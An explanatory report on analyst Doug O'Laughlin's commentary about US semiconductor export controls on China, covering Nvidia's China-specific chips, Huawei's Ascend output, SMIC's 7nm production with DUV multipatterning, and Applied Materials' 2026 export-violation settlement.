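# Doug O'Laughlin on US chip export controls and China's semiconductor industry

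## Who is Doug O'Laughlin, and which export rules does he judge?

Doug O'Laughlin is a financial analyst who writes about the semiconductor industry. He founded the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge and is president of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and artificial intelligence. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and he has commented on the effects ever since. His commentary is mostly financial, covering which companies lose or gain sales and what shareholders should assume.

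That angle goes back to his first job. In his short biography on Smartkarma, an investment research site, O'Laughlin writes that he went from college to Bowie Capital, a Texas investment firm, where he looked for high-quality companies that compound in value over many years. He then became interested in the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and in what its end would mean for chip stocks. He started Fabricated Knowledge to pursue the question.

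He is open about the limits of his technical expertise. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, he said that he writes almost everything from a financial perspective, applying "a medium-level understanding" of the technology to the economics of the companies. For deeper technical pieces, he starts with company histories and then looks for an engineer who can explain the technology. He once read a textbook on metrology, the measuring of chips during manufacture, and felt he understood nothing until an engineer explained it to him. His views on order books therefore probably deserve more weight than his views on whether a factory can get a particular process to work.

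O'Laughlin moved to SemiAnalysis between spring 2024 and January 2025. Around March 2024, the podcast Software Snack Bites introduced him only as the founder of Fabricated Knowledge. *ASML*, an index page of Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery, lists an interview of 14 November 2024 in which O'Laughlin and Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, discussed "big plans" for the firm. By 22 January 2025, the hosts of the episode listed in Metacast's *Doug O'Laughlin on the Semiconductor Industry Dynamics and Outlook* (2025) were introducing him as its president. According to ChinaFile, SemiAnalysis advises investors, technology companies and policymakers. Some of those clients presumably stand to gain or lose money from the rules he discusses.

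### The record of his views

His newsletter has occasional public posts, but the full archive is reserved for subscribers who pay $50 a month or $400 a year, according to Sidestack's directory entry *Fabricated Knowledge*. His work at SemiAnalysis is more often about China directly. The staff page SemiAnalysis' *Doug O’Laughlin* lists him as an author on articles about Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 AI system and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the latter covering export controls among other topics.

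Much of the rest comes from podcasts and interviews. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast and newsletter *ChinaTalk*, has had him on repeatedly, usually with Patel and sometimes with Jon Y, who makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel about semiconductors and business history. Schneider brought all three together on *ChinaTalk* to review the chip stories of 2024, including those about SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and Huawei, which designs phones, network equipment and AI chips. Stratechery had interviewed O'Laughlin and Patel together in September 2023.

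It is easy to credit O'Laughlin with Patel's opinions in these joint appearances, because the two agree on a lot and Patel talks more. In ChinaTalk's 2025 conversation *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel argued that Washington should have cut off chipmaking machines before it restricted one of Nvidia's chips. O'Laughlin's remarks were shorter. He observed that equipment suppliers in general, not only the Dutch company ASML, were reporting that Chinese customers had placed orders early, and he described how many layers of the chip industry Huawei now covers.

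### How a chip is made, and who sells the machines

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer and builds circuits on it one layer at a time. For each layer it goes through roughly the same cycle:

1. Deposit: a machine lays down a thin film of material.
2. Pattern: another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it through a kind of stencil. This is lithography.
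3. Etch: a further machine eats away the film wherever the hardened chemical does not protect it.
4. Inspect: instruments look for defects and check the dimensions.

An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and many hundreds of steps, and a small error early on can ruin the layers printed above it.

Few companies sell the machines. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are strong in deposition and etching, and the American firm KLA leads in inspection. This concentration makes export controls effective, since the American, Japanese and Dutch governments can together restrict most of the suppliers. The industry calls the machines "semicap" and the yearly spending on them WFE, for wafer fab equipment. O'Laughlin put worldwide WFE in 2022 at about $90–92 billion, which he called a guess.

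Chip manufacturing generations are named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, but they no longer correspond to any measured length on the chip. "7nm-class" means a generation about two steps beyond 14nm. The labels are loose. In ChinaTalk's *Semi Stories of the Year*, Patel said SMIC's 7nm process might be closer to an eight by its exact specifications. O'Laughlin calls advanced processes the "leading edge" and mature ones the "lagging edge".

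The wavelength of a scanner's light largely determines how fine a pattern a fab can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older type, use longer wavelengths, 193 nanometres in the most advanced models. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells them. A fab without EUV can still reach the 7nm class by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in succession. Each pass must align almost exactly with the last. The industry calls this precision overlay, and it matters more with each added pass.

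High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and packaged beside an AI processor. It supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to lay out a chip's billions of transistors before the design goes to a fab.

### The October 2022 rules and what followed

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, published the two-part rules that O'Laughlin has been judging since.

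One half of the rules covers finished AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send China chips above set levels of computing power and data-transfer speed, or computers that contain them. The requirement also applies to chips that foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make with American technology, which in practice means nearly every advanced chip in the world.

The other half covers the means of making chips. Here BIS drew its lines around factories, by what they produce. As eeNews Europe reported, a Chinese site falls under the licence requirement if it makes any of the following:

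- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors at 16nm or 14nm and below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18nm or less
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

BIS also set a "presumption of denial" for factories that Chinese companies own, but promised to decide case by case for those that multinationals own. TSMC could therefore obtain a one-year licence for its plant in Nanjing, while the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which had announced a 232-layer NAND chip that August, faced near-certain refusal.

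The government described the purpose of the rules in two slightly different ways. The law firm alert O'Melveny's *United States Imposes New Restrictions on Exports of Advanced Computing Chips* (2022) summarised the stated aim as addressing national security and foreign policy concerns about China's strategic and military goals. BIS described a broader aim at a public briefing six days after the rules were published. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), officials tied the rules to a September speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, and to the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Any verdict on the policy depends on which goal is used to judge it. Every smuggled shipment counts as a failure if the goal is to keep certain chips out of weapons programmes, but if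 the goal is to preserve a lead, the rules may still be working even when China makes real progress, so long as the United States moves faster.

BIS and the White House have revised the controls several times since. The main changes up to early 2026 were these:

- 17 October 2023: BIS changed the thresholds for AI chips and widened the equipment controls. The headlines collected in Fortune's *Semiconductors* presented the change as closing a loophole through which Nvidia had hoped to keep selling to China.
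- 2 December 2024: BIS put HBM under control, restricted more types of equipment, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of bodies to which exports need a licence.
- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In mid-June, as the chronology *A timeline of the US semiconductor market in 2025* records, Nvidia was not counting on any relief soon. Relief came in July, when the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China.
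- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and BIS then moved chips of that class from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

The US mostly tightened its export rules until mid-2025, then partly loosened those on finished chips. O'Laughlin formed his general outlook well before these changes, in the last three months of 2022.

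### His outlook in late 2022

O'Laughlin first wrote about the rules within days, in a piece that a third-party blog reposted on 15 October 2022 as *US Export Restrictions, Intel Layoffs, Applied Materials, and TSMC* (2022). He wrote that he had read the documents and begun his own account of the rules, but dropped it because other newsletter writers had already explained them well. He pointed readers to those writers and then discussed the consequences, which he called speculative.

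O'Laughlin most clearly endorsed the interpretation of Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who explained the rules in terms of AI and warfare. O'Laughlin wrote that he would have liked to call this fanciful, but he thought it "the correct lens". In this view, the United States was already fighting a future war by crippling China's ability to keep up in AI.

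Elsewhere in the post, O'Laughlin drew a different conclusion, calling the controls economic warfare and "intentionally punitive". Patel's overview had impressed him with their breadth. They treated even old supercomputers as critical, were vague about 16nm and caught some mature technology. The first company he named as hurt was YMTC, whose flash chips store data and do not run AI models. It is hard to see why a measure aimed narrowly at military AI would need to hit a storage company that hard. O'Laughlin did not reconcile his two readings, but they are consistent if Washington's target was the whole industrial base that Chinese AI would have to draw on, as Sullivan's talk of the largest possible lead suggests.

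He expected China to retaliate against American consumer goods, such as iPhones or Nike shoes, as it had against South Korean and Japanese cars in earlier disputes. During China's dispute with South Korea over the THAAD missile-defence system, Hyundai's sales in China fell 44.3% in a year, to 56,026 cars in March 2017, and Kia's fell 68%. During the dispute with Japan over contested islands, Toyota's monthly sales in China fell 48.9% and Honda's fell 40.5%. He doubted that Beijing could do the same in 2022, though, because the Chinese economy was weak and a boycott would have undermined the government's efforts to stimulate spending.

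This led to his gravest worry, that if China could not retaliate economically, "it might have to resort to something different", by which he meant invading Taiwan. He found the scenario hard to discount but gave no probability, and ended with "time will tell". The argument is weak because it assumes that boycotts were China's only economic weapon. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron, and from that August it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. He was right that Beijing would respond with economic measures, but he had expected consumer boycotts, and these measures targeted the chip supply chain.

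Two months later, on 15 December, he recorded *Semi Stories of the Year* with Patel and Schneider. He said the year's biggest story was that the American and Chinese supply chains had begun to separate, and that both governments now thought they would need complete chains of their own. He ranked the sharp downturn in chip demand second. He compared the separation to the internet, which had already split, and thought it would spread beyond chips, pointing to calls for a similar subsidy law for biopharmaceuticals. Patel called it an "economic Cold War".

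This has held up as a statement of what the two governments intended, but the separation itself has been slow. In the 2025 conversation Patel said that TSMC had made most of the silicon in Huawei's AI chips, and ChinaTalk's transcript quotes research naming Samsung as China's largest supplier of HBM. Even O'Laughlin's point about Chinese equipment orders could indicate either continued dependence or separation. A country that hurries to buy foreign machines still depends on them, but it may be hurrying because it expects to lose access, and the machines will go into the factories of a separate supply chain.

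Schneider suggested that more American industries would copy the chipmakers by declaring themselves strategic, asking for public money and pleading for continued access to China. O'Laughlin agreed that these companies wanted to have their cake and eat it too. In the transcript he says they want the subsidy and the ability to sell to China "conditionally", but ChinaTalk's headline uses "unconditionally". The headline's version fits the proverb better, because a firm that accepts conditions on its sales has given something up. O'Laughlin saw nothing scandalous in the companies' behavior, and said that their incentive is to protect their profits.

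He therefore advised investors to discount American companies' business in China, paying less for a dollar of profit earned there than for the same dollar earned elsewhere. Over a long enough period, he said, most of that business is at risk, and in an economic war the "cannon fodder" is probably the money that flows between the two countries. By his October figures, Applied Materials took about 27% of its revenue from China, so an investor who counted only half of that would be valuing a business about 13% smaller. O'Laughlin did not say how large the discount should be or when the losses would arrive, and without a date the warning is difficult to prove wrong. An investor who acted on it too early could also have missed several years of Chinese sales.

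## Do the rules keep advanced AI chips out of China?

O'Laughlin's first forecast about Nvidia was that its data-center business would "likely never recover" about $400 million of revenue. He made it in his October 2022 post, *US Export Restrictions, Intel Layoffs, Applied Materials, and TSMC*, using a figure that came from Nvidia. S&P Global reported that the US government told the company on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. Nvidia then said that about $400 million of Chinese sales that quarter were at risk if customers did not want its alternative products.

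Chinese customers did want a substitute chip, and by the following summer O'Laughlin himself thought Nvidia was probably selling them billions of dollars' worth. He had earlier assumed that if Nvidia could no longer sell two of its products in China, it would lose the buyers too.

### How the A800 and H800 passed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

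- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to working memory.
- It had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation.

The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so that speeds at different bit lengths can be compared. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

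The rules included a bandwidth condition because no single chip can train a large model. In an interview in *Why Nvidia Keeps Winning* (Schneider and Hauser, July 2023), O'Laughlin compared training to cutting up a pizza too big for any oven, baking each slice separately and putting it back together. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow links between them slow down training.

The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. It slowed the links between chips and left the processing power almost unchanged. The resulting A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Guru3D's *Nvidia introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*. The H800 was a similar variant of the H100. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote that such chips performed nearly as well as the originals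 in real AI work, and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

O'Laughlin did not yet see this as a failure. In the July interview he called BIS thoughtful because its rules let China buy as many chips as it liked but not connect them well enough to build the largest models. He acknowledged that Chinese companies might make up for the slow links with more H800s, at a cost he called "truly mind-boggling". The only Chinese rival to Nvidia he could name was Biren, whose product he thought was far behind.

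His confidence in the networking limit was misplaced. BIS concluded that October that some chips below its 2022 threshold were "nearly comparable" in their ability to train AI models. O'Laughlin had also changed his mind by then, and was calling the 2022 test a loophole that Chinese buyers exploited by ordering more chips. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on only about 2,000 H800s.

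### What the October 2023 rules measure

O'Laughlin discussed the revision in ChinaTalk's *New Export Controls!* within hours of the rules' release. He thought the change smart "but also pretty draconian", because it covered almost all of Nvidia's range. He was sure the company would come up with something clever, but expected any chip it could legally sell to China to be "very mediocre". He said that left domestic chips as China's only viable solution.

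The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two numbers. The first is a tidier version of the old processing score:

Total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. The second number, performance density, is the score divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a buyer could combine many small chips, each below the score limit, to match the power of the restricted ones.

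For chips that manufacturers design or market for data centers, the thresholds worked like this:

| Processing score | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence |
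| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | same notification |

The A800 and H800 failed immediately, because slower links no longer helped them.

O'Laughlin told Schneider that "the memory bandwidth restriction is really the killer", but the 2023 rule does not restrict memory bandwidth, and even the 2022 test left memory traffic out. He may have meant the bandwidth between chips, because he went on to say that linking many of them would now be much harder. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had just removed that limit. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) lists the removal among the main changes. Nvidia could give a chip that stayed under the new thresholds links and memory of any speed. In the same conversation, Patel correctly described the new test as one of performance and density.

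### The H20

A week later Patel and colleagues said flatly that Nvidia could not design another chip for China. They thought the density limit would push the company back to the level of the V100, a chip from 2017. By November SemiAnalysis was reporting that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China. O'Laughlin's hunch that Nvidia would find something clever was more accurate than his colleague's analysis.

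The most important of the three was the H20. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives its speed, from a seller's listing, as 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That makes the calculation short:

- Processing score: 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 line.
- Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 square millimetres = 2.9, under the 3.2 line that applies to any chip scoring 1,600 or more.

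TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same density for the H20, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The H20 is a cut-down H100, with a very large piece of silicon that does about 15% of the H100's work. The rule counts the whole area of a modern processor die, apparently including circuits that the manufacturer has switched off. Switching off circuits would therefore have much the same effect as padding a chip with blank silicon, which Patel and colleagues had expected the rule to prevent.

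Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory. The chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 4.0 terabytes a second. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100's processing score is nearly seven times as high, but it reads memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second and leaves its extra processors mostly idle.

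This is the H20's best case. An operator who serves many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them. Arithmetic then becomes the limit, and the H100 is faster. Still, SemiAnalysis said one of the new China chips runs language models over 20% faster than the H100. Guru3D noted that the links between chips also got faster, from 400 gigabytes a second on the A800 to 900.

Calling the H20 "mediocre" was therefore fair for training but wrong for running models, which it does well and which is a large part of the business. Patel had said in the October conversation that a popular model needs more chips to serve its users than to train it. Training now also involves more running of models, so the H20 is useful there too. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the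 attempts that succeed, consists mostly of running the model.

### What Nvidia sold

According to Nvidia's annual reports, its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, fell from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 to $5.8 billion the next year, then rose to $10.3 billion and $17.1 billion in the two years after that. These totals include gaming chips as well as the data-center business O'Laughlin was writing about, but they are hard to reconcile with a permanent loss. His pessimism looks more justified when measured by China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which fell from 26% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

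The biggest change came in April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to *A timeline of the US semiconductor market in 2025*, and eventually booked $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Its H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

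By then Washington had agreed to grant licences, but Beijing was pressing Chinese technology companies not to buy the chips, so American rules no longer explain the whole drop. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues doubted that demand itself had weakened and expected the pressure to end once Huawei ran short of memory. They also thought Beijing might be using the pressure to bargain for a better chip.

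A better chip, the H200, followed in December 2025, with what TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) describes as a 25% surcharge. Cao, in the South China Morning Post, cites a Bernstein Research estimate that puts its processing score at 15,832, higher than that of any Chinese chip then on sale and more than three times the score at which the 2023 rule presumed that a licence would be refused. The thresholds that O'Laughlin found draconian still determine which chips need a licence, but China's access to those chips now depends on whether Washington grants the licence and whether Beijing lets its companies buy them.

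### Are domestic chips viable?

O'Laughlin's claim that domestic chips were China's only viable route overlooked both the H20 and the option of renting chips abroad. Schneider had raised that option in July 2023, when Chinese companies were free to use Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centers. O'Laughlin doubted that the US would allow this for long. He also argued that distance would make the service slow, with replies taking a second or two in China, compared with about 60 milliseconds in America. That is a reasonable objection to serving customers from Virginia, but the delay hardly affects training, where no customer is waiting. More than two years later, Patel and colleagues reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained its Seed models on an American cloud service.

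Huawei's Ascend series is the main domestic candidate. In the April 2025 *ChinaTalk* conversation, Patel described a Huawei system that fills 16 racks, uses about 6,000 optical transceivers to connect its chips, and draws 550 kilowatts. Nvidia's competing rack draws 140 kilowatts. He estimated that the Huawei system delivers two to three times the performance and memory for nearly four times the power. He thought China could supply the extra power because it builds power plants more readily than the US does.

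O'Laughlin gave no figures for Huawei's chips, but he quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling Huawei the most formidable technology company in China. Huang's opinion needs some discounting, because making Huawei look strong helps Nvidia's case for selling to China, which is that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei.

TSMC made most of the silicon in Huawei's Ascend chips, so they were also less domestic than they looked. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei got around the ban by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in all, and that without them it would have produced far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025. They put shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

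SMIC can increasingly replace TSMC, but Huawei has no comparable replacement for foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at about eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. Seven million arrived in the month between BIS announcing its HBM controls in December 2024 and requiring full compliance. Once that stock runs out, Huawei depends on the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which they expected to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could make more than five million chips if it had unlimited memory.

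This is good evidence that the controls work, and it comes from a firm that has spent years pointing out their loopholes. It also shows that a ban without a month's notice would have kept out more than half of the stacks China got.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the important measure is the total computing power a country can produce, which is the quality of its chips multiplied by their number. He accepts that Huawei can link its chips without losing performance, so the 16-rack system does not worry him. Huawei's published roadmap shows nothing better than the 910C until late 2027, when Nvidia plans a chip 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match Nvidia's output that year, Huawei would need about 200 million chips. Even at yields that McGuire considers generous,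 this would take 11 million wafers, while TSMC's entire production is about 17 million a year.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was 200,000 chips, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's, but even a fourfold error would not close the gap with Nvidia. Schneider raised a more serious objection, that Nvidia supplies the whole world while Huawei mainly has to supply China. McGuire replied that Chinese demand is enormous and growing faster than Huawei's production. But he conceded that Huawei might support one serious AI company, and a single strong competitor could be enough to worry Washington.

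More recent figures support McGuire's view. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI rated Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expected the chips Huawei produced that year to have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, with HBM still the main bottleneck.

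## How did SMIC make 7nm chips for Huawei under the rules?

SMIC made the 7nm chips with an older type of Dutch scanner that it could still import, printing the finest layers in several passes. Most of its other machines came from American and Japanese firms, which were selling similar models to factories across China that made older generations of chips. SMIC's chip, the Kirin 9000S, went on sale in August 2023 as the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. It alarmed Washington because SMIC and Huawei were both on the Entity List and the October 2022 rules had set their threshold at 14nm.

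O'Laughlin and Patel discussed the phone soon afterwards in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. SMIC no longer names its newer processes by size in nanometres. Patel explained that N is its 14nm process, N+1 is roughly 10nm, and N+2, which it used for the Kirin, is roughly 7nm. SMIC had sold an N+1 chip before, but only for Bitcoin mining, which needs one simple circuit repeated many times. A phone processor combines a modem, graphics, camera processing and much else, so it is a far better test of a process.

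Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged the Kirin to be on par with Qualcomm phone chips one to two years old. They also found that an Arm processor core in the Kirin matched the speed and power use of the same core in a Qualcomm chip, which Samsung had made on a nominally newer 4nm process. This comparison makes SMIC look somewhat better than it should, because Samsung had struggled with that process. Still, they called SMIC's N+2 a true 7nm process based on its density.

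### Printing one layer several times

A formula from optics gives the finest line a scanner can print:

Resolution = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. An immersion scanner puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The factor k reflects how hard the engineers push the process. A chip-industry veteran writing as Lithos Graphien in *Litho World & Commerce* puts its practical minimum at 0.27. With these values, 193-nanometre light can print lines about 38 nanometres wide. If the gaps are equally wide, the lines repeat about every 76 nanometres, but the tightest wiring on a 7nm-class chip repeats about every 40.

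A fab without EUV closes the difference by dividing the work:

1. Engineers split the dense pattern into two or more sparse ones, each coarse enough for the scanner.
2. The scanner prints the first pattern, and an etching machine cuts it into a temporary hard layer.
3. The fab coats the wafer again. The scanner finds marks left by the first pattern and prints the second set of lines in the gaps.
4. The etching machine adds those lines to the same hard layer, and the fab repeats the cycle if there is a third or fourth pattern.
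5. A final etch copies the combined pattern into the chip.

Suppose each set of lines repeats every 80 nanometres, and each line is 20 wide. If the second set lands exactly in the middle, every gap is 20 nanometres. If it lands 5 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 15 and 25, and the narrow ones may let neighbouring wires touch, which is why overlay matters so much. According to Graphien, 7nm required three to four passes on a few critical layers, more than anyone had attempted with immersion scanners.

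A fab can spend money to improve its overlay, the alignment between a chip's layers. Fabs normally let a wafer go through any scanner in a matched group, which nearly doubles the alignment error compared with returning it to the same machine. SMIC could instead keep each wafer on one scanner for the hardest layers. A breakdown would then stop the line, but Graphien notes that ASML's immersion scanners run more than 97% of the time. SMIC could also slow the scanners to measure more alignment marks, or strip off a badly placed pattern and print it again. Reprinting 30% of the layers would take about 30% more scanners.

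Patel and his co-authors thought SMIC had enough scanner capacity for this. They had heard that its first 7nm fab would have 15 advanced immersion scanners, and they assumed 165 wafer passes an hour for each, half of what ASML advertises. That is about 1.78 million passes in a 30-day month, enough for nearly 30,000 wafers at 60 passes each. This estimate leaves out downtime and reprinting, and a 30% reprint rate would cut the output to about 23,000. On the other hand, they assumed all 60 passes would need the best scanners, although only about 40 of the layers were critical.

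TSMC had already made its first 7nm chips with immersion scanners in 2018, and Intel used the same series of scanners. Graphien traces the policy error to 2019, when American officials pressed the Dutch to block EUV sales because they assumed that only EUV could produce 7nm chips in volume. In January 2023, Patel warned that SMIC would reach 7nm with the scanners it could import.

### O'Laughlin's explanation

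O'Laughlin described a "giant loophole" in the rules, because a fab that buys deposition and etching machines for mature chips already has much of what it needs for advanced ones. Lithography sets how fine the pattern is, he said, and a machine that deposits metal for wide wires can usually do so for narrow ones.

O'Laughlin was broadly right, but some steps do need special equipment. The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) lists many such machines, including some that deposit ruthenium, a metal for very narrow wiring. BIS said that, with limited exceptions, fabs use the newly listed machines only for chips at 16/14nm and below. But BIS conceded O'Laughlin's point elsewhere in the rule. In several entries, it replaced "capable of" with wording such as "designed for", because the old phrase could cover machines that make mature chips. Douglas Fuller, who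 studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, objected in *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023) that a machine capable of advanced work could now escape the list if its maker had not designed it for that work.

The scanner in question was ASML's 1980i. O'Laughlin said that overlay was essentially the only difference between it and the controlled 2000-series. He asked whether ASML could fit better overlay parts when it serviced a 1980i, or whether Chinese engineers could make the improvement themselves. Graphien's account makes the second idea plausible, since careful operation alone improves the same machine's overlay. O'Laughlin offered no evidence that ASML had upgraded any of SMIC's scanners.

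He also pointed to the toolmakers' engineers. A customer with the newest machines has to work closely with the supplier, and Applied Materials has a large service business that helps fabs get the best out of its machines. Patel thought these engineers must often know what they are working on. If a fab asks for help depositing a 36-nanometre copper line, he said, it cannot be making 14nm chips, because no 14nm process has one. O'Laughlin was less sure. He suggested that Applied might leave the work to local Chinese staff, and said that with thousands of steps in making a chip it was "really hard to know".

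Suppliers elsewhere in Asia could provide some of the tools. O'Laughlin said Tokyo Electron has a full range, though it is often the second or third choice behind Applied Materials. South Korean firms make machines mainly for memory factories. He considered the contribution from these suppliers incremental. Three of the five largest toolmakers are American, and most of the steps between lithography and cleaning depend on them, so he concluded that there was "clearly" American help.

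The comparison with Intel impressed O'Laughlin most. Intel's 10nm process, later renamed Intel 7, is about as dense as N+2 but ran years late. O'Laughlin said SMIC had managed "to completely nail" what Intel could not, in less time and under restrictions. Patel replied that SMIC could buy all the equipment that Intel 7 used. TSMC had also already shown that the method worked, and SMIC had hired former TSMC engineers. Intel uses its process to make large processors in high volume, which is harder than making a phone chip. The comparison shows that the restrictions had not put 7nm out of reach, but it is weaker evidence that SMIC had become the better manufacturer.

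### Licences

Patel, but not O'Laughlin, also claimed that BIS handed out licences "like candy" and that SMIC could get whatever else it wanted through shell companies. As an example, he said that if Lam Research were asked about demand from mature fabs, it would answer that some companies had gone on the Entity List but ten new ones had appeared and were building fabs. He accepted that some of the new companies were real.

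Fuller's argument is closer to Patel's than to O'Laughlin's. He calls the Huawei chip "a direct result of loose licensing". A source close to the American toolmakers told him that BIS approved many sales that its own technical standards should have ruled out. For its older fabs, SMIC ordered machines that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use. Outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered spare parts for the Shanghai fab, and one vendor was right next to SMIC's Beijing fab. BIS was much stricter with the memory maker YMTC, which suggests that it could refuse sales when it chose to.

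Fuller's argument is stronger for American machines. Since December 2020, a supplier has needed a licence to sell SMIC anything covered by American export law. That included deposition machines that suit both mature and advanced chips, even if they weren't on a list of advanced equipment. SMIC could get such a machine lawfully only if an official approved the sale, and otherwise had to get it indirectly. O'Laughlin's point about dual-use machines helps to explain why an official might approve a sale. The loophole he describes was a real gap in the list for the 1980i, which ASML ships from the Netherlands.

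Neither man's explanation fits the timing perfectly. A fab needs months to install and tune a new machine, and a 7nm wafer then takes roughly another three months to make, so SMIC probably had most of the equipment for the first Kirins before October 2022. Loose licensing over the following year would have helped SMIC expand production more than start it.

### What Applied Materials did

In February 2026, Applied Materials, a supplier, agreed to pay about $252 million to settle a case over its conduct in that earlier period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the penalty as the legal maximum and its second-highest ever in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

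The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials used to ship the main modules to SMIC from Gloucester, Massachusetts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company began planning another route in spring 2020, when it expected restrictions on some Chinese customers. It would partly build the modules in Gloucester, send them with the remaining parts to South Korea for assembly and testing, and then ship them to SMIC. In September 2020, BIS told the company it needed licences for SMIC, and the next day a manager told staff to go "into hyper drive" on Korea.

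Between November 2020 and July 2022, Applied made 54 such shipments without a licence and attempted two more. The equipment was worth about $126 million. During the same period, the company applied for over 100 licences for SMIC alone, and it feared that SMIC would switch to foreign competitors while it waited for approval. The penalty was about a quarter of the more than $1 billion a year that Applied estimated it would lose if all of SMIC's business went elsewhere.

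Applied Materials admitted the conduct. It attributes the violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations and adds that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action (Applied Materials, 2026). BIS largely accepts this explanation. According to its order, Applied's trade staff believed the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. Substantial transformation is a test from customs law and appears nowhere in the export regulations.

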